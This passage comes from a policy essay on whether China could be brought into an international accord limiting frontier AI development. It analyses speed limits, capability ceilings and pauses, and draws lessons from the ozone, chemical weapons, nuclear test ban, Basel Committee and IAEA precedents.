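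The value of catching up can also outweigh almost any risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If parity were worth 300 in the example, a country would lose 90 by giving up its 30 per cent chance of reaching it, and gain only 50 from an accord that removed the whole 10 per cent risk. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari (2026) quotes in *AI slow down*, implies that he places a very high value on winning, so this reasoning is not unique to Beijing.

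A country has a further reason to race if it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "Saviour's Trap". The extra gain from being first equals the damage from a disaster multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. If the damage were 500, and Beijing thought a Chinese system had a 95 per cent chance of staying under control and an American one 90 per cent, being first would be worth an extra 0.05 × 500 = 25 to Beijing. Washington could believe the opposite and add the same 25, though they cannot both be right.

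The discussion so far has treated the leader's behaviour as fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which a leader and a laggard each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they think it would be less bad and they are nearly level, both race. Under some conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In "Subversion", the outcome that matters most for a laggard, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it an opening.

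The game comes from a preprint, and it reduces policy to a choice between two options. Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a joint pause more likely. But much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, including American ones, which are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders think.

### Speed limits and capability ceilings

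The design of an accord changes the follower's chance of catching up, and the leader's prospects move the opposite way. Suppose that each country puts its loss from a disaster at 500, and that parity would be a gain of 100 for the follower and a loss of 100 for the leader. Suppose also that a speed limit and a capability ceiling would each cut the risk of disaster from 10 to 4 per cent. Without an accord, the follower has a 30 per cent chance of parity. A speed limit that both countries obey reduces that chance to zero. A ceiling might raise it to 80 per cent, because the leader has to stop there while the follower catches up.

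| | Speed limit | Capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Value of extra safety to each country | +30 | +30 |
| Follower's chance of parity | Falls from 30% to 0% | Rises from 30% to 80% |
| Follower's total | 30 − 30 = 0 | 30 + 50 = +80 |
| Leader's total | 30 + 30 = +60 | 30 − 50 = −20 |

The follower would gladly sign the ceiling but has no reason to sign the speed limit, while the leader wants the speed limit and would refuse the ceiling. The leader would be equally safe under either. The two countries' totals add up to 60 in both columns, so compensation could win over the reluctant side. For a speed limit, the leader could give the follower something worth 20 and still be 40 better off. This works only if the compensation does not help the follower catch up, which is a problem when the follower most wants advanced chips.

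A ceiling's effect also depends on its height. If negotiators set it at the leader's current level, the leader has to stop at once. If they set it far above both countries, it may change nothing for years, and both may race up to it. A "pause" can work like a speed limit or a ceiling. If both countries must stop where they are, the gap remains and the follower is at the same disadvantage as under a speed limit. If the follower may keep working until it reaches the leader's level, the pause is a ceiling.

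*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that stops both countries where they are. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could advance. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that began after two years would need less than six. In the example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, because by then the leader would have too little time to respond to cheating. Gan assumed the payoffs, so these figures are not forecasts.

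In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An accord that gave China equal resources would therefore be harder to police, though more attractive to Beijing.

### How far the leader thinks it can slow down

Amodei (2026) made the best-known statement of the leading side's case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, provided developers spent the time on safety research. But he said democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". To protect it, he backed limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment,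 and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

This reasoning may understate how much room the leader has to slow down. A follower that learns from the leader has less to learn when the leader slows. In Gan's model, about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap even if the leader stops completely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in another rider's slipstream, and concludes that restrictions on American developers would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the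 American advantage in compute. If they are right, Washington could slow down for a while without Beijing's agreement. But the United States can use up its lead only once, and a one-sided slowdown does nothing to restrain the follower.

Amodei's September proposals for global talks included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, lists this limit as the third of four levels of possible coordination with China, which ranged from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made speed limits one of five principles for a law on frontier developers. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

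Under the proposed law, a developer that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei would also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposed no values for them. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

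If China adopted the same waiting period, a Chinese developer that was one generation of models behind would stay one generation behind, but its lag in months would grow. If each generation takes six months and the rule adds three, the lag would go from six months to nine. Amodei also wants to keep chip controls and limit China's remote access to data centres. Beijing would therefore accept the full slowdown and gain only a lower risk of disaster. In the example above, that would give it no reason to sign.

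The New Indian Express makes a related criticism, using the game by Roussel and colleagues. It argues that Amodei's plan assumes the laggard will keep racing and relies on export controls to stop it from overtaking. In the newspaper's reading of the game, the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and taking away its chips does not make it stop. That claim is slightly too strong, because compute is part of the capability gap in the game, so chip controls affect the laggard's chance of winning. But they do not make a country more afraid of disaster, while shared evidence about dangerous AI behaviour might.

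Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that the United States will ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would widen the American lead and so make the country more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

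Qian thinks people keep finding new reasons to believe China is about to win, even though Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones on tests. Some point to China's electricity supply, about twice America's, but extra power is of limited use without advanced chips. Others point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, although of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

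Her evidence that anxiety drives American policy comes largely from conversations and her own reading of the debate, so it cannot rule out that officials simply disagree about the size of the lead. Amodei also moved some way towards her position. He wrote in his November essay that the American lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's essay also expressed support for three bills to tighten chip controls. Until Washington says how large a lead would be enough, Beijing has little reason to believe that showing restraint would ever bring the controls to an end.

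### Penalties for staying out

Supporters of an accord without China sometimes expect pressure from its members to bring China in later. The economist William Nordhaus set out the standard version of this idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country benefits when others cut carbon emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, agreements without penalties collapsed. With tariffs of a few per cent, nearly every region joined when the carbon price was moderate. Very high carbon prices were much harder to sustain, because joining could cost more than the tariff.

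A penalty that a country avoids by joining an accord counts as a benefit of joining. If outsiders lose 10, the follower in the original example gains 40 from the accord and gives up 30, so it should join. But this assumes the penalty ends when the country joins. If the follower loses the same 10 inside or outside the accord, the penalty gives it no added reason to join.

China is close to that position. Export controls already limit the chips it can buy, so staying out of a new accord would deprive it of few more. The club could give China a strong reason to join only if membership restored some of its access to chips, and Amodei's plan would leave the controls in place.

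Another important difference from Nordhaus's tariffs is that a tariff raises revenue for the country that imposes it, while a ban on chip sales loses that country customers and gives the target a reason to build its own chip industry. Lifting the ban is also a risky reward, because the chips that would make membership worthwhile would help China catch up or break the agreement. A club could instead threaten to exclude Chinese AI services from its markets, which would be a new penalty for Chinese companies that still sell there.

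### What China accepted and refused in earlier agreements

China has faced similar choices over chemical weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear arms. The terms differed in whether they treated China as an equal, what China would have to give up and what it would receive.

| Agreement | Did it offer parity? | Main cost to China | Payment or penalty | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
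| Montreal Protocol | Yes, after a delay | Replacing chemicals used in a growing industry | Money, extra time and a trade ban on outsiders | Joined in 1991 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, no weapons for anyone | Inspections of its chemical industry | Access to chemical trade, and help with abandoned Japanese weapons | Ratified in 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | No, it preserved a gap in test experience | Ending nuclear tests | Very little | Signed in 1996 but did not ratify |
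| Trilateral nuclear arms talks | No | Revealing and possibly freezing a small arsenal | No known payment | Refused |

#### The ozone agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators. China used little of these chemicals per person, but its use was set to grow quickly as more families bought refrigerators. China and India refused to join without financial help. The United States at first opposed a new fund for developing countries, then gave way shortly before a meeting in London in June 1990. Governments there agreed on a fund of $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined a year later.

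The fund paid developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Every country had to reach the same limit of zero, but developing countries got more time. Rich countries had to end nearly all CFC production and use by 1996, while developing countries did not have to freeze their use until 1999 and had until 2010 to end it. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with outsiders, so China would have lost something by staying out, as in Nordhaus's model.

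China mostly complied. It closed its remaining CFC plants in 2007, ahead of schedule, but air measurements from South Korea and Japan later revealed new emissions of one of the chemicals from eastern China. After researchers published these findings, the government tightened enforcement and emissions fell. Researchers could detect the violation without entering a Chinese factory, but an accord on AI training would be harder to check because training leaves no comparable trace in the air.

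#### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members, so China did not have to accept a lower limit than the great powers. The United States and Russia each had to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes. China declared that it had once produced chemical weapons but had no stockpile left. China also benefited because the treaty obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

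The main drawback for China was inspection. The convention provides for routine visits to chemical plants and also lets members request short-notice inspections of any suspicious site. Chinese negotiators feared that rivals would use these for spying or harassment. In 1993 Washington accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search in Saudi Arabia found none. China nevertheless ratified the convention in April 1997, days before it took effect. Members would soon stop trading certain chemicals with non-members, a serious threat to a country with a large chemical industry.

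China thus accepted foreign inspectors when the rule applied equally and refusing carried a penalty. But no member requested a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so that period did not show whether China would let inspectors into a sensitive site over its objections. The United States had similar reservations, and its 1998 law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

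#### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty resembles an AI speed limit because it would have preserved the advantage of the countries that were ahead. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, and China 45. Data from past tests help a country maintain its warheads and improve its computer simulations, so ending tests would leave China with much less data than the other two. The treaty offered China no fund or delayed schedule.

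China still signed on the first day, 24 September 1996. The figures overstate how much it gave up by doing so. China had carried out six tests during the negotiations, the last in July 1996, and these probably helped it finish new warhead designs. It also won concessions on inspections, which need the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has used the lack of American ratification as a reason to delay its own.

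A signature without ratification is a weaker commitment than China made on ozone or chemical weapons. But China announced an end to its tests and has publicly maintained that policy for three decades. In 2020 the US State Department questioned whether activity at China's test site was consistent with a complete ban, though it did not publish proof of a prohibited explosion. The case suggests that China might accept a limit on AI that keeps it behind if it has first reached a level it considers sufficient. It might also speed up its AI work while negotiations continue.

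#### Talks with Washington and Moscow

In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into nuclear arms talks with Russia. China then had about 320 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, while the United States and Russia each had around 4,000 in their military stockpiles. A freeze would have locked in a gap of more than ten to one. An equal ceiling at the American or Russian level would have allowed China to build thousands more, which Washington did not want.

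In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join nuclear arms talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he did not expect this to happen. Talks also threatened China's secrecy. A small nuclear force can survive an attack partly because the enemy does not know exactly where its weapons are, so disclosure would harm China more than it would harm a country with thousands of warheads. The US envoy, Marshall Billingslea, warned that Washington could outspend its rivals in an arms race, but he is not known to have offered Beijing anything in return for joining.

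The threat did not work. By 2025 China had about 600 warheads, and in August of that year its Foreign Ministry called a request to join disarmament talks with the two larger powers "neither reasonable nor realistic". This is the closest precedent for asking China to limit the pace of its AI development while it is behind. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can deter an attack with far fewer nuclear weapons than its rival has, but nobody knows whether a country that is second in AI would be similarly secure.

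### Whether China changed its view

These decisions could reflect a changed view of security or only a better sense of China's interests. In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished adaptation, in which a government changes its tactics because circumstances or pressures have changed, from learning, in which it changes its basic beliefs about security. He found more evidence of adaptation than of learning in China's arms control policy in the 1980s and early 1990s. China joined more agreements, but most of its leaders still saw international politics as a contest in which relative power mattered most.

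Johnston's later book *Social States* (2008) complicates this account by arguing that material interests alone cannot explain why China accepted the test ban, which limited its relative power and brought little material compensation. Johnston argued that Beijing cared about its image. Most countries wanted the treaty, including many developing states whose approval China valued, and Chinese leaders did not want to be blamed for wrecking it. He called this "social influence", in which a government changes its behaviour to gain approval or avoid disapproval without necessarily changing its mind.

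Such pressure depends on China standing visibly apart from most other countries, and on AI it doesn't stand apart as long as Washington rejects global rules. If Washington endorsed a limit that most of the world supported, refusing it would damage China's image far more. Even then, the effect might be weaker than in 1996, when China was much poorer and still trying to regain international acceptance after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

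Johnston also found that taking part in negotiations changed who spoke about arms control inside China. The government needed experts who could follow technical talks, and some of them came to support limits more strongly than the armed forces did. A similar group could form around AI if Chinese officials and scientists met foreign counterparts regularly to discuss escaped agents and dangerous training methods. Liu Chong's proposal for jointly defined halts to training shows that some advisers already support limits. But a few advisers cannot outweigh the disadvantages to China of an accord that keeps it behind and gives it nothing in return.

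## How the Basel Committee brought in outsiders

China adopted the banking rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision long before it had a vote on them, whereas it joined the ozone and chemical weapons agreements after years of talks about their terms. The committee sets international standards for how much money banks must hold to absorb losses. It began in the 1970s as a group of rich countries and now includes China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which makes it a tempting model for an AI accord that starts without China.

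### A committee without legal powers

In June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, in the middle of a trading day. Banks abroad had already paid it Deutschmarks but never received the dollars it owed them in New York. Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed the same year. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), most of them from Western Europe and North America, responded by creating the Basel Committee, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS)'s *History*. The BIS, based in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks and hosts the committee's secretariat.

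The Basel Committee's current charter (2018) gives its decisions no legal force. The charter is not a treaty, and the committee is not an international organisation in the legal sense, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out. Members decide by consensus, so one country can hold up a standard. Only national regulators enforce the agreed standards. Each member undertakes to write them into its own law by a set date and to let other members review the result.

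This arrangement already answers much of the sovereignty objection Kratsios raised at the Security Council. American officials help write Basel standards, and American regulators then decide what becomes binding on American banks. The United States has taken part on these terms for half a century.

The committee considers new members based on how important their banks are to international financial stability, not on how they are governed. An AI body with an equivalent test would have to admit China, and it could turn away most of the governments that signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

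### The 1988 capital rule

The committee's best-known standard sets a minimum for a bank's capital, the money that absorbs its losses before depositors lose anything. After the Latin American debt crisis began in 1982, committee members worried that the largest banks had too little capital. They also wanted to stop banks from countries with lower capital requirements from undercutting their foreign competitors.

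Under the rule of July 1988, a bank multiplied each loan by a weight for its risk, added up the results and held capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total. Corporate loans had a weight of 100 per cent and home mortgages 50 per cent. A bank with $100m of each would calculate:

(100% × $100m) + (50% × $100m) = $150m

8% × $150m = $12m

The bank therefore needed $12m of capital for its $200m in loans and could fund the other $188m with deposits and other borrowing. If it replaced the corporate loans with mortgages, it would need only $8m of capital.

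American and British regulators could not get the whole committee to agree on a minimum level of capital, so in January 1987 they announced a common standard of their own. Foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet it too in New York and London. Japan, whose banks were expanding quickly with little capital, reached an agreement with the United States and Britain within the year, and the committee published its proposal that December. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on shares as capital.

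The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that Washington had used access to its market to shift costs onto Japanese banks. But the economist John Wagster had found in 1996 that those banks' shareholders gained as the accord took shape, so the concession may have been worth more than the rule cost. Either way, a pact between two countries grew within a year to include their main commercial rival. Japan, however, was an American ally and already sat on the committee.

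### How the rule reached non-members

Members of the Basel Committee had until the end of 1992 to apply the 8 per cent minimum capital ratio. According to the Committee, virtually all countries with active international banks eventually introduced it, although most had played no part in setting it.

Banks from non-member countries needed to do business in the members' financial centres. In 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden huge losses and fraud by spreading its business across borders. Congress then passed a law barring foreign banks from opening American branches unless the Federal Reserve was satisfied with how their home countries supervised them. In 1992 the committee set minimum standards for supervising international banks, which let a host country turn away a bank whose home supervision fell short. A government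 that wanted its banks in New York or Frankfurt now had a practical reason to regulate them as members did.

The need for credit also gave outsiders a reason to adopt the committee's rules. Banks lend to each other constantly, and the 8 per cent capital ratio gave lenders a simple number for comparing borrowers. A bank whose regulator did not require the ratio could expect harder questions and higher interest rates. From 1999 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also reviewed bank supervision against the committee's principles, including in countries with no seat on the committee.

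The 1988 rule disadvantaged outsiders such as Thailand, which had no vote on the rule's risk weights and still has no seat on the committee. The rule favoured members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. A loan to an OECD government required no capital, while a foreign-currency loan to most other governments had a weight of 100 per cent. For a bank outside the OECD, the weight depended on the length of the loan. Lending $100m to a Thai bank for two years required $8m of capital, but lending it for less than a year required only $1.6m. Some economists later blamed this difference for encouraging the short-term loans that foreign banks pulled out of Asia in the crisis of 1997.

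The committee brought outsiders into some of its work before it offered them seats. In 1996 supervisors from 140 countries endorsed a report on cross-border supervision that members and non-members had drafted together. The next year the committee published 25 core principles for supervising banks. Officials from China and Russia helped draft them, though China could not vote on the committee's capital rules until 12 years later.

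### China's route to a seat

China put the 8 per cent minimum into its Commercial Bank Law in 1995, but its largest banks had too many bad loans to meet it. In 2004 a new banking regulator issued detailed rules modelled on the 1988 accord, with a deadline of January 2007. By the regulator's figures, the banks that met the minimum at the end of 2003 held less than 1 per cent of the industry's assets. Five years later almost all banks met it, partly because the government had put tens of billions of dollars from its foreign reserves into the biggest ones.

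Countries outside the committee had no vote, but they could choose which rules to adopt and when. In 2003 China's chief banking regulator, Liu Mingkang, told the committee that China would keep the 1988 rules for some years instead of moving to Basel II, a more complicated successor that relied partly on banks' own risk models.

Foreign markets were clearly part of the reason for the reforms. Three of China's four largest banks sold shares in Hong Kong in 2005 and 2006, and investors wanted capital ratios they could compare. In November 2007 the Federal Reserve allowed China Merchants Bank to open a branch in New York, the first approval for a Chinese bank since the 1991 law. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China followed in 2008. But Beijing also had a pressing domestic reason to act, since its banks had needed repeated rescues. Market access alone probably does not explain the reforms,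 so an AI accord that relied only on market access would depend on it more than Basel did.

China joined the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis had started in the United States and Europe, under rules the committee's founders had written, and the founders needed the large emerging economies to help contain it. In November 2008, G20 leaders asked the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. The committee invited seven countries to join in March 2009, including China, India and Russia, and in June it invited the remaining G20 countries, along with Hong Kong and Singapore. The number of member jurisdictions roughly doubled in three months, and China took part in negotiating Basel III, the stricter rules that followed the crisis.

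### Grading the rules

In 2012 the committee began sending teams of officials to compare each member's regulations with Basel III. The teams graded the regulations compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Many members, including China, amended their rules while the review was under way. By the end of 2016 the committee had reviewed every member's capital rules. It then turned to liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

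| | Capital rules | Liquidity rules (2017) | Final Basel III standards at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Compliant (2013) | Compliant | In force since January 2024 |
| United States | Largely compliant (2014) | Compliant | Proposed in 2023, not adopted |
| European Union | Materially non-compliant (2014) | Largely compliant | Mostly in force since January 2025; new rules on trading risk postponed to 2027 |

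China's rules scored higher than those of the United States and the EU, the two powers that had dominated the committee. The United States lost marks mainly on securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities, because Congress had stopped regulators from relying on credit ratings. The EU had excused its banks from holding capital against some risks in derivatives contracts with companies, pension funds and governments. It kept the exemption after the review, and the poor grade had no formal consequence.

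These grades measure how closely the written rules follow the standard, which is much easier to check than whether banks obey them. In 2019 Chinese authorities took over Baoshang Bank, and later disclosed that its controlling shareholder had drained it of about 150 billion yuan. This happened even though China's regulations had received a good grade. The United States had a similar gap. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after regulators had exempted banks of its size from the full liquidity standard. An AI review that compared only national laws would miss both kinds of failure.

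### Delay and dilution

The committee completed Basel III in 2017, and members originally had until January 2022 to apply the last part. Its most disputed element limits how far a large bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Suppose the standard method puts a bank's weighted assets at $100m and the bank's model puts them at $60m. The new floor is 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, so the bank must count at least $72.5m. Its minimum capital, at 8 per cent of weighted assets, rises from $4.8m to $5.8m.

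American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and estimated it would raise the capital requirements of the largest banks by about 16 per cent. The banks campaigned hard against it, including with television advertisements. By the end of 2025 the regulators had twice changed course and still had no final rule. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but softened the floor for several kinds of loan until the early 2030s. It also twice postponed the part on trading risk, citing the delay in the United States.

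This is a bad sign for an AI accord with the same legal form. When one government delays, others have a reason to wait, because their companies will complain about losing business to the country that has done nothing. AI developers would make the same complaint, and their market moves much faster. A member can also leave altogether. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes the OECD's 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax as unravelling after Trump withdrew the United States. That overstates the damage, since many countries have kept the tax, but American companies escaped much of it.

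China's on-time adoption of the Basel rules is harder to interpret. The state controls its largest banks, so they could not fight the rules as openly as American banks did, and strong capital ratios help them abroad. Bank capital also has little military value, and safer Chinese banks make the American banks that deal with them safer too. A shared test for whether an AI agent can escape its test environment would resemble bank capital rules in some of these ways, but a capability ceiling would restrict abilities that could also help one side break into the other's military networks.

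### Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board

At the Évian lunch, Carney likened Altman's proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, a neighbour of the Basel Committee, according to an OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Hemmadi (2026), in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*, attributes the account to OpenAI's Lehane. Neither report quotes Carney directly, so the comparison comes second-hand from a company that wanted the forum.

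G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to monitor the whole financial system, including funds, insurers and markets as well as banks. Its members include central banks, finance ministries, regulators, the IMF and standard-setting bodies such as the Basel Committee. The board looks for dangers that could spread, coordinates the response and checks whether countries do what they agreed to do, while the committee works out the detailed rules for banks.

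The Financial Stability Board has already taken up frontier AI. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers about the risk of cyberattacks. He called on authorities to support safe and responsible release of new models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The board cannot make a developer hold a model back.

Carney's public remarks fit the board better than the committee. In June, after Washington's export controls led Anthropic to shut down two models, he compared the situation to the links between banks that had spread the 2008 crisis. "We have similar things in terms of model risk," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. His point was that too many users depended on a few models. In Shenzhen on 18 November he called the absence of global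 governance an "enormous risk", according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. He said countries should at least develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. The board does similar work in finance, and none of it requires agreement on a technical threshold.

Altman's forum was supposed to set common testing standards, which is closer to the Basel Committee's work. Brookings also chose the committee as a model for AI, because national regulators enforce its rules. However, Brookings wrongly said the G7 created the committee after the 2008 crisis.

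Of the executives at Évian, Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries", and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, spoke of aligning standards "between the democracies". The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, has included China from the start. It covers 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 more through regional groups, according to the board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). A body limited to democracies would lack the broad membership that made the board useful after 2008, when it needed to include every large financial system.

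Carney appears to want China involved. In September he urged the United States, China and France to work with Canada on regulating AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. In Shenzhen he said he had discussed a possible framework with Xi.

Membership has brought China better terms on at least one rule. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board required the world's most important banks to hold extra funds that could absorb losses if they failed. Most had to reach the first target by 2019, but banks based in emerging economies, at the time four Chinese ones, had until 2025. The final requirement was the same for every bank. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries more time.

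### Russia after 2022

Like China, Russia joined the committee in 2009, and in 2016 the committee graded its capital and liquidity rules compliant. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging network. On 10 March the BIS suspended the central bank from all its services, meetings and other activities.

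The committee does not seem to have expelled Russia. It had 45 members from 28 jurisdictions before the invasion, and *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial regulator, the KNF, gave the same figures in April 2026. The Financial Stability Board's total of 24 also includes Russia. But the committee normally meets at the BIS and relies on BIS staff, so a central bank shut out of the BIS can't have taken much part in its work, even if it is still listed as a member. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, formally suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but insisted that Russia still had to follow its standards.

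The bodies therefore survived the break, but Russia's participation mostly ended. Its capital rules lasted better than its seat at meetings, because they are Russian law and Russia still needs solvent banks. Domestic rules adopted under an AI accord might last in the same way. If China had already required its laboratories to test agents before release, it would have its own reasons to continue during a crisis. Shared incident reports and visits by foreign experts would probably stop, just when each side most needed to know whether an attack on its networks came from an escaped agent or from the other government.

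Russia's compliant grades from the Basel Committee did not protect it from losing access to foreign markets, as Chinese officials have surely noticed. If Beijing accepted AI rules in return for chips or customers, it would have to assume that a conflict over Taiwan could suddenly end those benefits, however well it had followed the rules.

Milder hostility has done much less damage. China has stayed in both financial bodies through the tariff disputes that began in 2018 and the later chip controls. In December 2026 its central bank and the IMF held a joint meeting on AI and financial stability, where the bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, warned that AI-related financial risks in one country could spread to others. Global Times' *China's central bank governor says the country's AI financing structure 'healthy'* also reports that he criticized risky borrowing in "certain countries". Evidently,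 the two sides could still discuss a shared danger while competing over the technology that caused it.

### What could take the place of market access

Outsiders followed the banking rules because they wanted something the members controlled. Access to American models could give many countries a similar incentive. Lehane hoped that common standards would offer a "pathway" to continued use of frontier models. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A government without a frontier developer might adopt testing rules to join such a scheme, as a small country once adopted the capital rule for the sake of its banks.

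China has less to gain from the scheme. Its companies build their own models, which trail the American ones by months, so access would only save it some time. The scheme might also be less attractive to other countries than it looks. A bank that met the conditions for a New York branch could plan on keeping it in normal times, but in June even allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two models without having broken any rule. Carney's advice afterwards was to "build out and diversify".

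Chips would tempt Beijing far more, but Washington has been restricting China's access to them. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its rules against Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Chips are also a riskier reward than bank branches, because American regulators can close a branch in New York but cannot take back a chip already in a Chinese data centre. Renting out computing power from data centres outside China would be easier to reverse, but the November rules were meant to prevent that.

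The right to sell AI services is the closest equivalent to a branch licence. A hospital group or a bank in Europe might buy a Chinese AI system if a regulator had approved it, and the regulator could easily withdraw its approval. The prospect of approval would influence Beijing only if Chinese companies could win it. The Federal Reserve had written conditions for foreign banks and approved Chinese applicants that met them, even while Washington and Beijing were quarrelling over trade and the exchange rate. The United States has no such conditions for Chinese AI companies. American officials treat their products mainly as a security threat, and a Chinese developer that adopted every American safety test would have no regulator to apply to.

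## How the International Atomic Energy Agency holds rival states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had both Cold War superpowers as members from its first year, 1957, whereas the Basel Committee began among friendly countries and took 35 years to admit China and Russia. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It also applies safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The leaders who called in September 2026 for an international AI institution had something like the IAEA in mind, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

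The IAEA has kept rival states as members partly by demanding very little of the strongest ones. Its inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, and they have never had the right to inspect the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals. This arrangement suits an agency whose main task is to stop weapons from spreading. It would suit AI only if the main danger were the technology spreading to more countries, rather than what the leading developers are already building.

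### Peaceful help in return for inspection

An earlier attempt to control nuclear energy failed because neither superpower would make the first concession. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and offered to give up its own bombs once that control was in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the American bombs destroyed before inspections began. A UN commission argued for six years about how much inspectors should see before the UN dissolved it in 1952, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026).

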